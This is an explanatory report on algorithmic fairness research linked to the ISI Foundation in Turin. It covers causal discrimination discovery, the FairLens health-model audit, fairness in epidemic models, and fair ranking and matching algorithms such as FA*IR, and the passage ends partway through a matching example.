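# Research on algorithmic fairness, bias and responsible AI at the ISI Foundation in Turin

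## The ISI Foundation, its fairness researchers and their basic concepts

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that studies discrimination in decisions people make with the help of software, such as whom to interview for a job, whom to lend money to, or whose profile to show first. One of the European groups in the field worked at the ISI Foundation (Istituto per l'Interscambio Scientifico, or Institute for Scientific Interchange), a private nonprofit research institute in Turin, Italy. From about 2015 to 2022, the computer scientist Francesco Bonchi and his co-authors searched records of past decisions for discrimination, designed rankings and matchings that are fair by construction, and studied how recommender systems affect the visibility of minorities. Bonchi then moved to CENTAI, another institute in Turin. Since then, ISI's fairness work has mostly concerned epidemic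 models and social inequality.

### The institute and its funding

By its own account the ISI Foundation began in 1983 with the support of the CRT Foundation, a grant-making body of banking origin that serves Piedmont and the Aosta Valley. The CRT Foundation is still the main funder, according to ISI Foundation's *Research* page. It pays through the Lagrange Project, a programme of research, scholarships and prizes that started in 2003. The project has cost it more than €53 million and supported over 800 young researchers, by the figures in ISI Foundation's *Progetto Lagrange-Fondazione CRT* (2025), a press release from December of that year. (An undated web page, ISI Foundation's *The Lagrange Project*, has €44 million, presumably an older total.)

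The money supports four research areas: computational and digital epidemiology, computational social science, data for social impact and sustainability, and complex systems and data science. Complex systems, such as epidemics, cities and markets, have many interacting parts, and the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from any one of them. The institute has had the most practical effect in public health. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the World Health Organization use its tools to monitor and forecast disease.

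Fairness is a small part of the ISI Foundation's research. In November 2026, one of the six latest publications on its home page was about fairness. *Fairness in infectious disease modeling*, which was listed first, is a 2026 article in *Nature Communications* whose authors include ISI's Nicolò Gozzi. The other five dealt with political talk on Reddit, the GameStop share saga, diet videos on YouTube, disaster reports and scenarios for respiratory disease. The December 2025 call for ten Lagrange fellowships, worth €23,000 each, doesn't list algorithmic bias among its topics, which include epidemic forecasting, urban mobility, migration, poverty and socioeconomic inequality.

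### Francesco Bonchi and the move to CENTAI

Before he came to Turin, Bonchi was director of research at Yahoo Labs in Barcelona, where he led the Web Mining group, according to *Francesco Bonchi*, an author note from the bookseller Alibris. He seems to have come to fairness through work on privacy. Between 2006 and 2008 he chaired workshops on privacy-preserving data mining, and he co-edited a book on the subject. *Algorithmic Bias*, a tutorial by Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo for the KDD data-mining conference in August 2016, lists him as research leader at ISI and head of the Algorithmic Data Analytics group.

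He later became ISI's deputy director, responsible for industrial research, and then its scientific director. His biographies are clear about the order of these posts but less clear about the years. As scientific director he also coordinated a research area called "Learning and Algorithms for Data Analytics", and he was part-time research director for big data at Eurecat, the technology centre of Catalonia, in Barcelona. His two co-authors on the 2016 tutorial, Sara Hajian and Carlos Castillo, worked at Eurecat at the time.

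The bank Intesa Sanpaolo set up CENTAI (Center for Artificial Intelligence) with a team of scientists in March 2022 and presented it to the public that June. CENTAI is a company with about fifty staff, owned 49% by the bank and 51% by the scientists, according to Intesa Sanpaolo's *Introducing CENTAI, Advanced Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence Based in Turin* (2022). Bonchi joined the board. He is also CENTAI's co-founder and research director, and chief executive of Sound of Mind, the holding company through which the researchers own their majority, according to a *breve biografia* (short profile) from the Italian government's Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria (department for information and publishing). The profile also lists him as still working part-time at Eurecat.

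Bonchi continued to work on fairness after moving to CENTAI. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 conference paper by him and three co-authors on balancing utility and fairness in submodular maximization, a family of problems in which one picks a small set of items and each further pick adds less than the one before. This paper could be mistaken for ISI work because an old page on the foundation's website, *Francesco Bonchi*, still lists him as scientific director, with his papers up to 2023.

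The scientific director is Ciro Cattuto. The ISI Foundation's staff lists from April and October 2025 both give him that post, and neither includes Bonchi. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *Ciro Cattuto*, he has a doctorate in physics and helped found SocioPatterns, an international collaboration that measures face-to-face contact with wearable sensors. Alessandro Vespignani became president in October 2022, the year CENTAI was founded, according to the ISI Foundation's *Prof. Alessandro Vespignani has been appointed as the new President* (2022). Since the scientific director is a physicist and no successor group carries the name of Bonchi's old group, it is not surprising that fairness research at ISI now appears within epidemiology.

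### Ties to the rest of Europe

The most important connection for the fairness papers is with Barcelona. Castillo co-wrote studies on rankings, the room rental market and people recommenders (systems that suggest whom to follow or befriend), and Hajian co-wrote studies on causal discrimination, rankings and recommender systems. Much of what might be called ISI's fairness research is therefore joint work between Turin and Catalonia and should be credited to both.

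ISI's fairness research has little visible connection to European Union funding. ISI has had more than 150 partners, in most member states, in EU-funded projects over about a decade. None of the projects on its research page has fairness or responsible AI in the title, and many concern epidemics. The closest is *Gender and Urban Mobility*, on women's and girls' unequal access to city transport, but it is not about algorithms. The page is not a register of grants, so ISI may have had an EU fairness project that is not listed there.

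The 2016 fairness tutorial, which had an ISI author, received partial funding from TYPES, an innovation project under the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, and from ACCIÓ, the Catalan trade and investment agency. The acknowledgement does not identify which partner held the EU grant, but it was more likely the one in Barcelona, since two of the three authors were at Eurecat and the other funder was Catalan.

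Fosca Giannotti of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and Nuria Oliver of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, two members of ISI's scientific advisory board, do work close to the topic. Giannotti wrote a 2015 paper with Hajian and others on mining patterns from data without exposing individuals or discriminating against groups, which the KDD tutorial cites. Both advisers also signed a 2021 article on personal data and the containment of COVID-19, together with Bonchi, Cattuto, Vespignani and many others. These are working contacts, but an advisory seat is still weak evidence of what an institute itself studies.

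The same caution applies to treating ECML PKDD, one of Europe's main machine-learning conferences, as a mark of ISI's standing. The conference came to Turin in September 2023 with Bonchi and Elena Baralis as general chairs, but Intesa Sanpaolo's *Turin Hosts First International Special Day on AI for Financial Crime Fight* (2023) names Turin Polytechnic and CENTAI as the hosts, with support from a consortium against financial crime, and does not mention ISI.

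### What counts as discrimination

The 2016 tutorial is a convenient introduction to the ideas behind the group's papers. Hajian and colleagues open with two findings about online advertising, both of which could arise without any programmer intending harm. Advertisements for high-income jobs reached men much more often than women, and advertisements for arrest records were significantly more likely to appear beside searches for distinctively black names.

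A *protected group* is a set of people who share a trait, such as gender or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. Computer scientists call the dataset column that records this trait the *sensitive attribute*. *Direct discrimination* is worse treatment because of the protected trait, as when an employer rejects a candidate for being a woman. *Indirect discrimination* happens when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a minimum height for police recruits applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. European law allows such a rule only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it, so a statistical gap can suggest indirect discrimination but doesn't prove it.

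Deleting the sensitive attribute before a model learns from the data does not remove the bias, because other columns correlate with that attribute. An invented lender has 100 female and 100 male applicants, all equally likely to repay. Its loan officers have approved 40 of the women and 60 of the men. An engineer deletes the gender column and trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the remaining data, which show that 80 of the women and 20 of the men have taken a career break. Suppose the officers ignored career breaks. Of the 100 applicants with a break, they then approved 44, made up of 32 women (40% of 80) and 12 men (60% of 20). Of the 100 without one, they approved 56, made up of 8 women and 48 men.

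So a career break lowers the predicted chance of approval, although it has nothing to do with repayment. If the lender now approves every applicant whose predicted chance is above one half, it approves all the people without a break, 20 women and 80 men. The gap between men and women was 20 percentage points when the officers decided and is now 60, even though the model doesn't use gender. Hajian and colleagues argue more generally that software that learns from past decisions can reflect or even amplify historical discrimination, and that suppressing the sensitive attribute doesn't solve the problem. Without the gender column, the lender can also no longer measure the gap or use most methods for closing it, because they require data on group membership.

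### Fair to groups or fair to individuals

*Group fairness* is a requirement on how a protected group fares as a whole. In its simplest form it demands equal selection rates:

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{protected}) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{not protected})$$

Other versions require the group to make up a minimum share of the selected candidates. All of them are easy to check, but they do little to determine which members of the group get the places. An employer could satisfy the equation by choosing the best men and picking women at random.

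*Individual fairness* is a requirement on how each person is treated, for example that similar people are treated similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), which the tutorial cites:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two people, $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person $x$ each possible outcome, $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task. If two applicants are nearly alike, their chances must be nearly alike. Choosing $d$ is difficult because somebody has to decide which differences between people matter for a job or a loan, and if that judgement is prejudiced, the formula will preserve the prejudice.

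The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a rule reserves four of ten places for a protected group, and two candidates with almost the same score are competing for the last unreserved place and the last reserved one. Depending on who else applied, one may get in and the other not, purely because of group membership. In later work on rankings, Bonchi and David García-Soriano start from this conflict and ask how fair a ranking can be to individuals once a group rule is in force.

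### Finding discrimination and preventing it

Hajian and colleagues divide the technical work into two parts. One part, *discrimination discovery*, means searching records of past decisions for evidence of discrimination. One technique in their survey adapts the "situation test" from legal practice, in which two applicants who differ only in, say, ethnicity apply for the same flat. The analyst takes a rejected member of the protected group from a database, finds the most similar past applicants inside and outside the group, and compares how often each set succeeded. Other techniques use classification rules, Bayesian networks or probabilistic causation. Bonchi and Hajian used probabilistic causation themselves in a causal-network study with Bud Mishra and Daniele Ramazzotti.

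*Fairness-aware data mining* means building models that avoid discriminatory decisions even when their training data are biased. One can intervene at three points:

- Before training (preprocessing), the engineer changes the data, for instance by giving more weight to the women whom the loan officers approved. Any learning method can then use the result, but clean data do not guarantee a fair model.
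- During training (in-processing), the engineer builds the fairness requirement into the learning algorithm. This gives the most direct control, at the price of a separate solution for each type of model. The tutorial covers versions for naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and several others.
- After training (postprocessing), the model stays as it is and the engineer adjusts its output. FA*IR, the group's best-known ranking algorithm, takes this route: it reorders candidates who already have scores. That makes it usable with a model nobody can inspect, though it has to take the scores largely on trust.

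Bonchi also worked on privacy and explanation, which affect whether people can hold the users of an algorithm to account. In 2019 he took part in "The Responsibility Challenge for Data", a panel at the SIGMOD database conference, with H. V. Jagadish, Tina Eliassi-Rad, Lise Getoor, Krishna Gummadi and Julia Stoyanovich. X2R2, a 2020 tool by Tom Rolandus Hagedoorn, Raj Kumar Pan and Bonchi, helps analysts explore re-identification risk, the danger that someone can match a supposedly anonymous record to a named person. At KDD 2021 Carlo Abrate and Bonchi presented counterfactual explanations for classifiers of brain networks, which are graphs of the connections between brain regions. A counterfactual explanation shows a similar case that the classifier would label differently, so a doctor can see what led to the result. This work is related to the fairness research but provides no evidence about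 discrimination.

The studies by Bonchi's group and his former colleagues at ISI provide three kinds of evidence. Audits check existing data and models for unequal treatment or unequal performance. Algorithms come with proofs that their output meets a stated fairness condition. Measurements and simulations of recommender systems track who becomes visible to whom.

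## Detecting discrimination in past decisions and unfairness in health models

A discrimination claim generally has to show that a protected trait caused the worse treatment. *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) pointed out that existing methods of discrimination discovery mostly measured correlation, and proposed a causal method instead. Bonchi and Hajian wrote the paper with Bud Mishra of New York University and Daniele Ramazzotti of the University of Milano-Bicocca.

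They illustrate the difficulty with a Dr. Seuss story about the Sneetches, creatures who enjoy certain privileges only if they have a star on their belly. Machines in the story can add or remove the star, so anyone can see how the same Sneetch fares with and without it. Nobody can switch a job applicant's gender in this way, so an analyst has to infer the causes from records of past decisions.

### From a table of records to a causal network

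The method turns a table with one row per person into a Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN), a graph of probable causes. It takes its name from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who held that a cause must come before its effect and make it more likely.

1. Every attribute value becomes a node, for example "gender = female" or "loan = denied". The analyst first has to cut numerical attributes such as age into ranges.
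2. The analyst puts the attributes in order of time. An arc can run from gender to income but not from income to gender, because a person's gender comes first. Between attributes on the same level of the order, an arc may run either way.
3. An arc from a cause $c$ to an effect $e$ must also satisfy $P(e \mid c) > P(e \mid \neg c)$, where $\neg c$ means that $c$ is absent. The arcs that pass both tests are *prima facie* causes, and some of them will be spurious.
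4. The program prunes the graph with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit to the data and penalizes complexity:

$$\text{score} = \text{log-likelihood} - \frac{\log s}{2} \times \text{number of parameters}$$

Here $s$ is the number of records. Starting from an empty graph, the program adds or removes one permitted arc at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. Every arc $(v, u)$ that remains gets the weight

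$$W(v,u) = P(u \mid v) - P(u \mid \neg v)$$

To measure discrimination against a group, the program sends many random walks through the network from the group's node. At each node, the program picks the next arc with a probability proportional to the arc's weight. A walk ends when it reaches the favourable or the unfavourable decision, and starts again if it reaches a dead end. The group's discrimination score is the share of walks that end at the unfavourable decision.

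Part of a gap may have a lawful reason. A bank may refuse people with low incomes, for instance, and in a given dataset more women than men may have low incomes. To allow for this, the analyst names a factor that the law accepts and counts how many of the walks to the unfavourable decision pass through it:

$$\text{explainable share} = \frac{\text{walks from the group through the factor to refusal}}{\text{all walks from the group to refusal}}$$

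The formula leaves the hardest judgement to the analyst, who must decide which factors are legitimate grounds for a decision. Bonchi and his co-authors write that if being female actually causes low income, and low income causes refusal, this is indirect discrimination that a method should detect. But if the analyst declares income a legitimate factor, the same path through the network counts as explained rather than discriminatory.

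Another version works for individuals and for subgroups such as young women. It uses personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's original ranking method in which the walk starts from several nodes and keeps jumping back to them. The score compares how often the walk visits each of the two decisions.

### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

The best test of the method is an old puzzle about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the table that Bonchi and colleagues use, the university admitted 43.7% of the men who applied and only 30.4% of the women. The departments' own figures look quite different:

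| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% |
| B | 520 | 60.2% | 25 | 68.0% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% |
| All | 2,651 | 43.7% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower because only 7% of them, compared with about half of the men, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

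Gender comes before the decision, and the rejection rate was 69.6% for women against 56.3% for men. "Female" therefore passes both of Suppes's tests as a cause of rejection, and only pruning removes the arc from "female" to rejection. In the finished network, "female" leads to departments C, D, E and F, which lead to rejection, while "male" leads to A and B, which lead to admission. Every walk from "female" to rejection passes through a department, so the explainable share is 1. Bonchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent discrimination came from which departments women applied to.

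That seems right, but the network also shows how crude the discrimination score is. The arcs from "female" have weights of 0.201, 0.047, 0.142 and 0.045, so 46% of walks go to department C. The only arc out of each of the four departments leads to rejection, and the one from C has a weight of just 0.039. Women therefore get the maximum discrimination score of 1 and men get 0, although Berkeley admitted 557 women and rejected 1,493 men. The method keeps only arcs that raise a probability, so it can score a slight tendency as a certainty.

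The network also does not show the largest gap in the table, which favours women in department A. It cannot contain an arc from "male" to "rejected", because step 3 uses only overall rejection rates and men had the lower one. The table does not record why women applied to the more selective departments, or whether anybody steered them there.

### Scores on income and credit data

*Adult*, a standard dataset of 48,842 people, contains no decisions, so the authors treat an income above $50,000 as the favourable decision and anything lower as the unfavourable one. The scores therefore describe income gaps. Black people score 0.994, women 0.98, men 0 and husbands 0. The occupation category "other service" lies on 31% of the walks from "female" to low income, while executive and managerial jobs lie on 81% of the walks to high income for husbands.

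Bonchi and colleagues count such clear-cut scores as a strength, but the Berkeley result suggests more caution. In *Adult*, 12.1% of Black people and 25.2% of everyone else have the higher income, a gap of 13 percentage points, about the same as the gap between men and women at Berkeley. A score of 0.994 is a poor guide to the size of a gap. It does reveal a pattern that older methods can miss, since rule-based programs often ignore groups below a set share of the data, and Black people are just under 10% of this dataset.

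The German credit data, 1,000 bank customers labelled as good or bad risks, give odder results. People over about 52 score 0.86 and single men 0.79, while unskilled residents score 0. Three bands for length of residence, including the shortest and the longest, score 1. The network has only 102 arcs among 73 nodes, so one or two arcs may determine where most of a group's walks end, and these figures are therefore weak evidence.

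A simple comparison of rates in the same data suggests discrimination against foreign workers, with 30.7% of them labelled bad risks against 6.25% of other customers. In the causal network the foreign-worker node has no arcs, which the authors present as a false alarm avoided. But the comparison group has only 32 people, so a missing arc may just mean too little data. (The published row for foreign workers doesn't add up, either. It has 298 bad and 667 good risks and a total of 968, and the text says 963.)

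### How causal are the results?

Step 3 amounts to a test for positive correlation, as the paper acknowledges, so only the time order and the pruning can make the network causal.

The journal version, *Exposing the probabilistic causal structure of discrimination* (Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), adds an algorithm that searches for the time order when the analyst can't supply one. On *Adult*, the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring groups stay the same, and the score for women falls only from 0.98 to 0.94. The explainable shares change more. For men, the share of walks to high income that pass through managerial jobs rises from 59% to 77%. Searching for the best-fitting order also can't reliably recover the direction of a cause, because the chains A → B → C and C → B → A can fit the same data equally well. The article itself makes this objection to ordinary Bayesian networks.

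An unrecorded cause can lead to a more serious error. If the Berkeley table had no department column, the arc from "female" to "rejected" would raise the log-likelihood by about 41 and incur a penalty of about 4, so it would survive the pruning. The method would then report unexplained discrimination, even though the admissions were the same.

Bonchi and colleagues prove that the network converges to the correct model as the number of records grows without limit. The proof requires a correct and complete time order and uniformly random errors. It also assumes that an effect occurs only when all of its causes are present. This is unrealistic for lending, because if being female were a cause of refusal, the bank would never refuse a man, apart from recording errors. Without this assumption, the authors claim only that the network matches part of the correct model, provided that the causes of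 an effect are independent of one another.

They also discuss the computer scientist Judea Pearl's objection that raising an event's probability is not the same as causing it, and that only an intervention can settle whether something is a cause. They answer that this is largely irrelevant to their problem because nobody can run randomized experiments on discrimination. This answer is weak because the lack of experiments makes causal claims harder to check without making correlations better evidence for them.

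In April 2019, Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2019) published a correction to the journal article. It moves one misplaced citation and credits the Sneetches analogy to *Measuring Racial Discrimination*, a 2004 book by Rebecca Blank, Marilyn Dabady and Constance Citro. The correction does not change the method, the theorem or the results.

### FairLens and clinical predictions

ISI researchers later applied the idea of an audit to software that predicts illness. *FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a hospital to test a commercial decision support system before buying it. Three of the five authors, Alan Perotti, André Panisson and Paolo Bajardi, were at ISI. Cecilia Panigutti was at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and Dino Pedreschi at the University of Pisa. The Piedmont region and Intesa Sanpaolo's innovation centre funded ISI's share of the work,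 and the Pisa authors had European research grants.

FairLens needs no access to the system's code or training data, only the ability to query it at will. The hospital runs the system on its own past patients and compares the predicted diagnoses with the recorded ones:

- The auditor divides hospital visits into groups by age, gender, ethnicity and type of insurance, alone or in combination. Insurance stands in for social status.
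- For each group, FairLens measures how far the distribution of predicted diagnoses lies from the distribution of recorded ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- FairLens ranks the groups by this distance. For a group that the auditor selects, it lists the diagnoses that the system predicts too often or too rarely.
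- An explanation program then looks for features of the patients' histories that go with a particular error and condenses them into rules.

For the demonstration, Panigutti and colleagues used data on the 43,697 patients with at least two admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. They themselves trained and tuned Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, on 80% of these patients, then audited it on the rest. Patients over 65 dominated the list of badly served groups. The system predicted heart valve disorders, which can require surgery, too rarely for Asian patients over 65 (286 visits).

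The statistical evidence for any single group is weak. The authors compared 340 overlapping groups with random samples of the same size and marked those with a distance above the 95th percentile. With that many comparisons, one would expect about 17 groups to exceed that threshold by chance.

The explanations vary in quality. For 13 of the 19 Asian patients whose heart valve disorder the system missed, the rule is that the previous visit had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A doctor could use that information, but the rule for five others has eleven conditions, including a history of breast cancer, colon polyps and a do-not-resuscitate order, and it is hard to see what anyone would learn from it.

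The researchers also tested whether FairLens can find a known bias. They removed 90% of the patients with "other" insurance from the training data and trained a biased model on the rest, then trained a baseline model on a random sample of the same size. Overall accuracy hardly differed. The 30 most probable diagnoses included 67.1% of the correct ones in the biased model and 68.3% in the baseline. Standard accuracy measures for each insurance group hardly changed either. In the FairLens ranking, however, "other" rose from second place to first among the three types of insurance, and the Wasserstein distance for that group clearly increased. The success is modest because "other" had already been a close second, but it shows that comparing distributions can reveal a bias that is not visible in ordinary accuracy figures.

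A more basic limit is that FairLens treats the recorded diagnoses as correct, although they are billing codes, which contain errors and sometimes reflect what an insurer will pay for. If doctors have long overlooked a disease in some group, a model that misses it as often as they do will pass the audit. Panigutti and colleagues leave it to the auditor to decide whether a disparity is unfair, and they had not yet tried the tool with a panel of medical experts.

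Some of this work has since moved to CENTAI with its authors. *Auditing Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-Ray Image Classifiers*, by Bel Bordes and Perotti, who was then at CENTAI, examines whether earlier findings about such classifiers can be reproduced. Bonchi has worked on a harder case, in which the auditor has a finished ranking of people and can't query the system that produced it. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, by Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, presents Condor, a method that tests whether gender or race drives the order of the ranking rather than features relevant to the task.

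### Fairness in epidemic models

A model can also be unfair even when it isn't used to judge individuals. Health authorities use epidemic models to plan hospital beds and vaccinations, and a model that is accurate for a whole city can still be wrong about its districts. Suppose a model predicts 500 hospital admissions in each of two districts, but the true numbers are 800 in the poor district and 200 in the rich one. The predicted total is right, but an authority that relies on the model and divides its beds equally will leave the poor district short.

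Tizzoni, Nsoesie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the socioeconomic divide in computational modeling for infectious diseases*, argued that modellers had paid too little attention to socioeconomic differences. Poorer people bore the heaviest burden in the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009, for example. They recommended collecting better data on disease and behaviour and building socioeconomic data into the models themselves. *Ethnic inequities in mathematical models for respiratory infectious diseases* (2026), a systematic review, found only 28 studies that model the transmission of respiratory disease and report results by ethnic group.

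Two of the comment's authors, Michele Tizzoni and Nicola Perra, later wrote *Fairness in infectious disease modeling* (2026) with Li and ISI's Nicolò Gozzi. While the comment gave recommendations, the article proposes a mathematical framework for evaluating the fairness of an epidemic model, using principles from social epidemiology, the study of how social conditions affect health. The authors applied it to several types of model, using the early spread of COVID-19 in London, New York and Santiago de Chile and the 2016 Zika outbreak in Colombia. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes and COVID-19 through the air, so the framework isn't limited to one kind of disease.

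The authors also built their definition of fairness into the design of vaccination strategies, and report that this improved both health equity and the overall effect of vaccination. This result is important if it holds up, because people often assume that a fairer distribution must be less efficient. It is plausible where the groups with the worst health outcomes also spread much of the disease, but it may not hold for every disease or city.

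Researchers elsewhere have audited COVID-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) examines a collection of forecasts from more than 50 research groups and finds that predictive performance differed significantly with race and with how urban an area was. Like FairLens, such an audit needs a trustworthy record of what happened, and case counts miss people who never took a test.

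Researchers can use records to prove that a gap exists and to discredit an explanation for it, as they did with the department figures at Berkeley, but they can't use them to prove that nobody discriminated. Admissions tables omit women who never applied because they expected a rejection, and hospital databases omit illnesses that no doctor noticed. To show that a trait caused a decision, researchers need either strong assumptions, like those behind the Suppes-Bayes network, or an experiment, such as a situation test with matched applicants. Experiments can't test decisions that have already been made.

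## Ranking and matching algorithms with proven fairness guarantees

Bonchi and several co-authors also tried to prevent discrimination in new decisions. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) describes a postprocessing algorithm of the same name for lists of people such as job candidates. Bonchi was the only author at ISI. Meike Zehlike and Mohamed Megahed were at TU Berlin, and the other three worked in Barcelona.

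The motivating example comes from XING, a career website used mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, a search there for economists returned one woman in the first ten profiles, although women made up 27% of the first forty. The share of women a recruiter sees therefore depends on how far down the list they read, so a fairness rule for the whole list is not enough.

### A test on every prefix

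A *prefix* is the first few places of a ranking. The user of FA\*IR chooses a target share $p$ for the protected group and a significance level $\alpha$. The test then asks how likely it is that a prefix would contain so few protected candidates if someone had filled each place by tossing a coin that comes up "protected" with probability $p$. A prefix of length $i$ with $x$ protected candidates passes if

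$$F(x; i, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{i}{j} p^j (1-p)^{i-j} > \alpha$$

A ranking satisfies *ranked group fairness* if all its prefixes pass.

Take $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, with women as the protected group. Three men at the top are acceptable, because a fair coin produces three men in a row 12.5% of the time. Four men are not, because that happens only 6.25% of the time. The same calculation for longer prefixes gives the minimum number of women in each:

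| Length of prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, each test at 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum, each test at 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The algorithm sorts the men and the women into two queues by score and fills the list from the top. If the table requires another woman at the current place, it takes the best remaining woman. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate of either sex. If every man scored higher than every woman, women would get the fourth, seventh and ninth places. That is three places out of ten when the target $p$ is one half, so on a short list the guaranteed share can be well below $p$.

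The table includes the second row because the test runs on every prefix, so a fair ranking has many chances to fail. A list drawn by fair coin tosses has a 6.25% chance of failing at the fourth place, a 3.1% chance of first failing at the seventh, and a 3.5% chance of first failing at the ninth. In total, it fails within the first ten places 12.9% of the time, more than the intended 10%, and the excess grows with the length of the list.

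Zehlike and her co-authors therefore use a stricter significance level for each test. They found an efficient way to compute the overall failure rate exactly, so a program can search for the level that brings it down to $\alpha$. For 1,000 places and $p = 0.5$, that level is 0.0096, or about 1%. Short lists may have no exact solution. With ten places, the overall rate jumps from 11.1% to 7.5% as the level for each test drops below 6.25%. The correction also moves the protected group down the ranking. In the example, the women move from places 4, 7 and 9 to 5, 8 and 10.

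### What the proof covers and what the ranking costs

If each group has at least as many candidates as there are places, the ranking is guaranteed to pass the test on every prefix, and within each group a higher score always means a higher place. Zehlike and colleagues also prove that no other ranking with these two properties gives the unluckiest rejected candidate a smaller loss, measured as the gap between that candidate's score and the lowest score on the list. Among rankings that tie on this measure, FA\*IR also minimizes the largest such gap between people on the list.

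They compared the method with ranking by score alone and with a 2015 method by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which gives each protected candidate the score of the unprotected candidate at the same percentile of their own group. For example, a woman who scores higher than 90% of women gets the score of a man who scores higher than 90% of men. The data included German credit ratings, the score distribution of the SAT (a US college admission test), and data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The last two columns show the most places any one person lost in the new order.

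| Data and protected group | Share by score alone | Share, FA\*IR | Share, Feldman | Places lost, FA\*IR | Places lost, Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans (top 1,000) | 25% | 46% | 51% | 319 | 393 |
| COMPAS, women (top 1,000) | 28% | 28% | 19% | 1 | 278 |
| Credit, under 25 (top 100) | 9% | 15% | 15% | 7 | 8 |
| Credit, under 35 (top 100) | 24% | 50% | 55% | 30 | 36 |
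| SAT, women (top 1,500) | 49% | 57% | 56% | 365 | 241 |

FA\*IR usually disturbed the order less, but in two of the five rows it also admitted fewer protected candidates, which makes it easier to preserve the order. The fairest comparison is probably for credit customers under 25, where both methods reached a protected share of 15%. There the largest score gap in the order was 0.04 with FA\*IR and 0.17 with Feldman's method, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the row for women in COMPAS shows, Feldman's method can also take places away from a protected group that was already doing well, because it equalizes the two score distributions, whereas FA\*IR only sets a minimum.

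In these tests, FA\*IR never lowered ranking quality by more than 1.5%, as measured by NDCG, a standard metric that gives most weight to the top places. But an average over a thousand people can hide a large loss to one of them, and one person in the COMPAS ranking dropped 319 places.

The code and data for FA\*IR are public. Zehlike, Tom Sühr, Carlos Castillo and Ivan Kitanovski later turned the algorithm into FairSearch, a set of open-source libraries with a plug-in for the search engine Elasticsearch. The libraries make FA\*IR easy to install, but they are not evidence that any employer or job site uses it.

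### Several protected groups

The 2017 method handles only one protected group. Running it separately for two groups doesn't work, because both may be due the same position in the ranking, and each run treats the other group as unprotected. Merging the groups doesn't work either. If biased scores hurt young applicants more than black applicants, the method can fill the joint quota with black applicants and leave the young ones at the bottom.

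Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, replaced the coin with a die that has one side for each group. Bonchi, still at ISI, was again a co-author. With two protected groups, a target of one third for each and $\alpha = 0.1$ (before correction), the first four places must contain two people from the first group, two from the second, or one from each. A tree of permitted combinations replaces the single minimum for each prefix, and each choice limits the later ones. One protected group can therefore be missing from the first four places if the other has two people there, but it must appear soon after.

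The guarantees are weaker than in the original. The researchers found no formula for the corrected significance level, so their program estimates it by rolling the die to generate many fair rankings and counting how many fail. They also deliberately gave up the proof that the ranking is the best possible by score. They assume that bias affects each group's scores differently, so comparing scores between groups has little meaning. The method can treat intersections, such as young black women, as groups of their own, but the number of groups rises quickly with each added attribute.

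### Lotteries that are fair to individuals

All these methods protect groups by ranking some individuals lower than their scores alone would. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) gives an example with four men and four women, in which every prefix from the third place on must be at least half male and half female, rounding down. By score alone, the order would be M1, M2, W1, M3, M4, W2, W3, W4. The closest valid ranking is M1, M2, W1, W2, M3, W3, M4, W4. M3 loses one place and M4 loses two, while M1 and M2 keep theirs. M4 might accept the quota but still object to losing the most places when other valid rankings exist.

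David García-Soriano and Bonchi, who were both at ISI, argue that the fair approach is to draw lots among the valid solutions. They first developed the idea for matching problems. *Fair-by-design matching* (2018, published in a journal in 2020) covers the case where applicants are either suitable for a job or not, with no scores or quotas. An ordinary program finds one assignment that fills as many jobs as possible, so who gets a job may depend on something as trivial as the order of names in the file.

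Suppose Anna and Ben are suitable only for job 1 and Carla only for job 2. Anna and Ben should each have a 1/2 chance of getting job 1. Carla should always get job 2, since that doesn't hurt anyone else. A rule that gave everyone the same chance would have to lower Carla's chance to 1/2, which would leave job 2 empty half the time without helping Anna or Ben.

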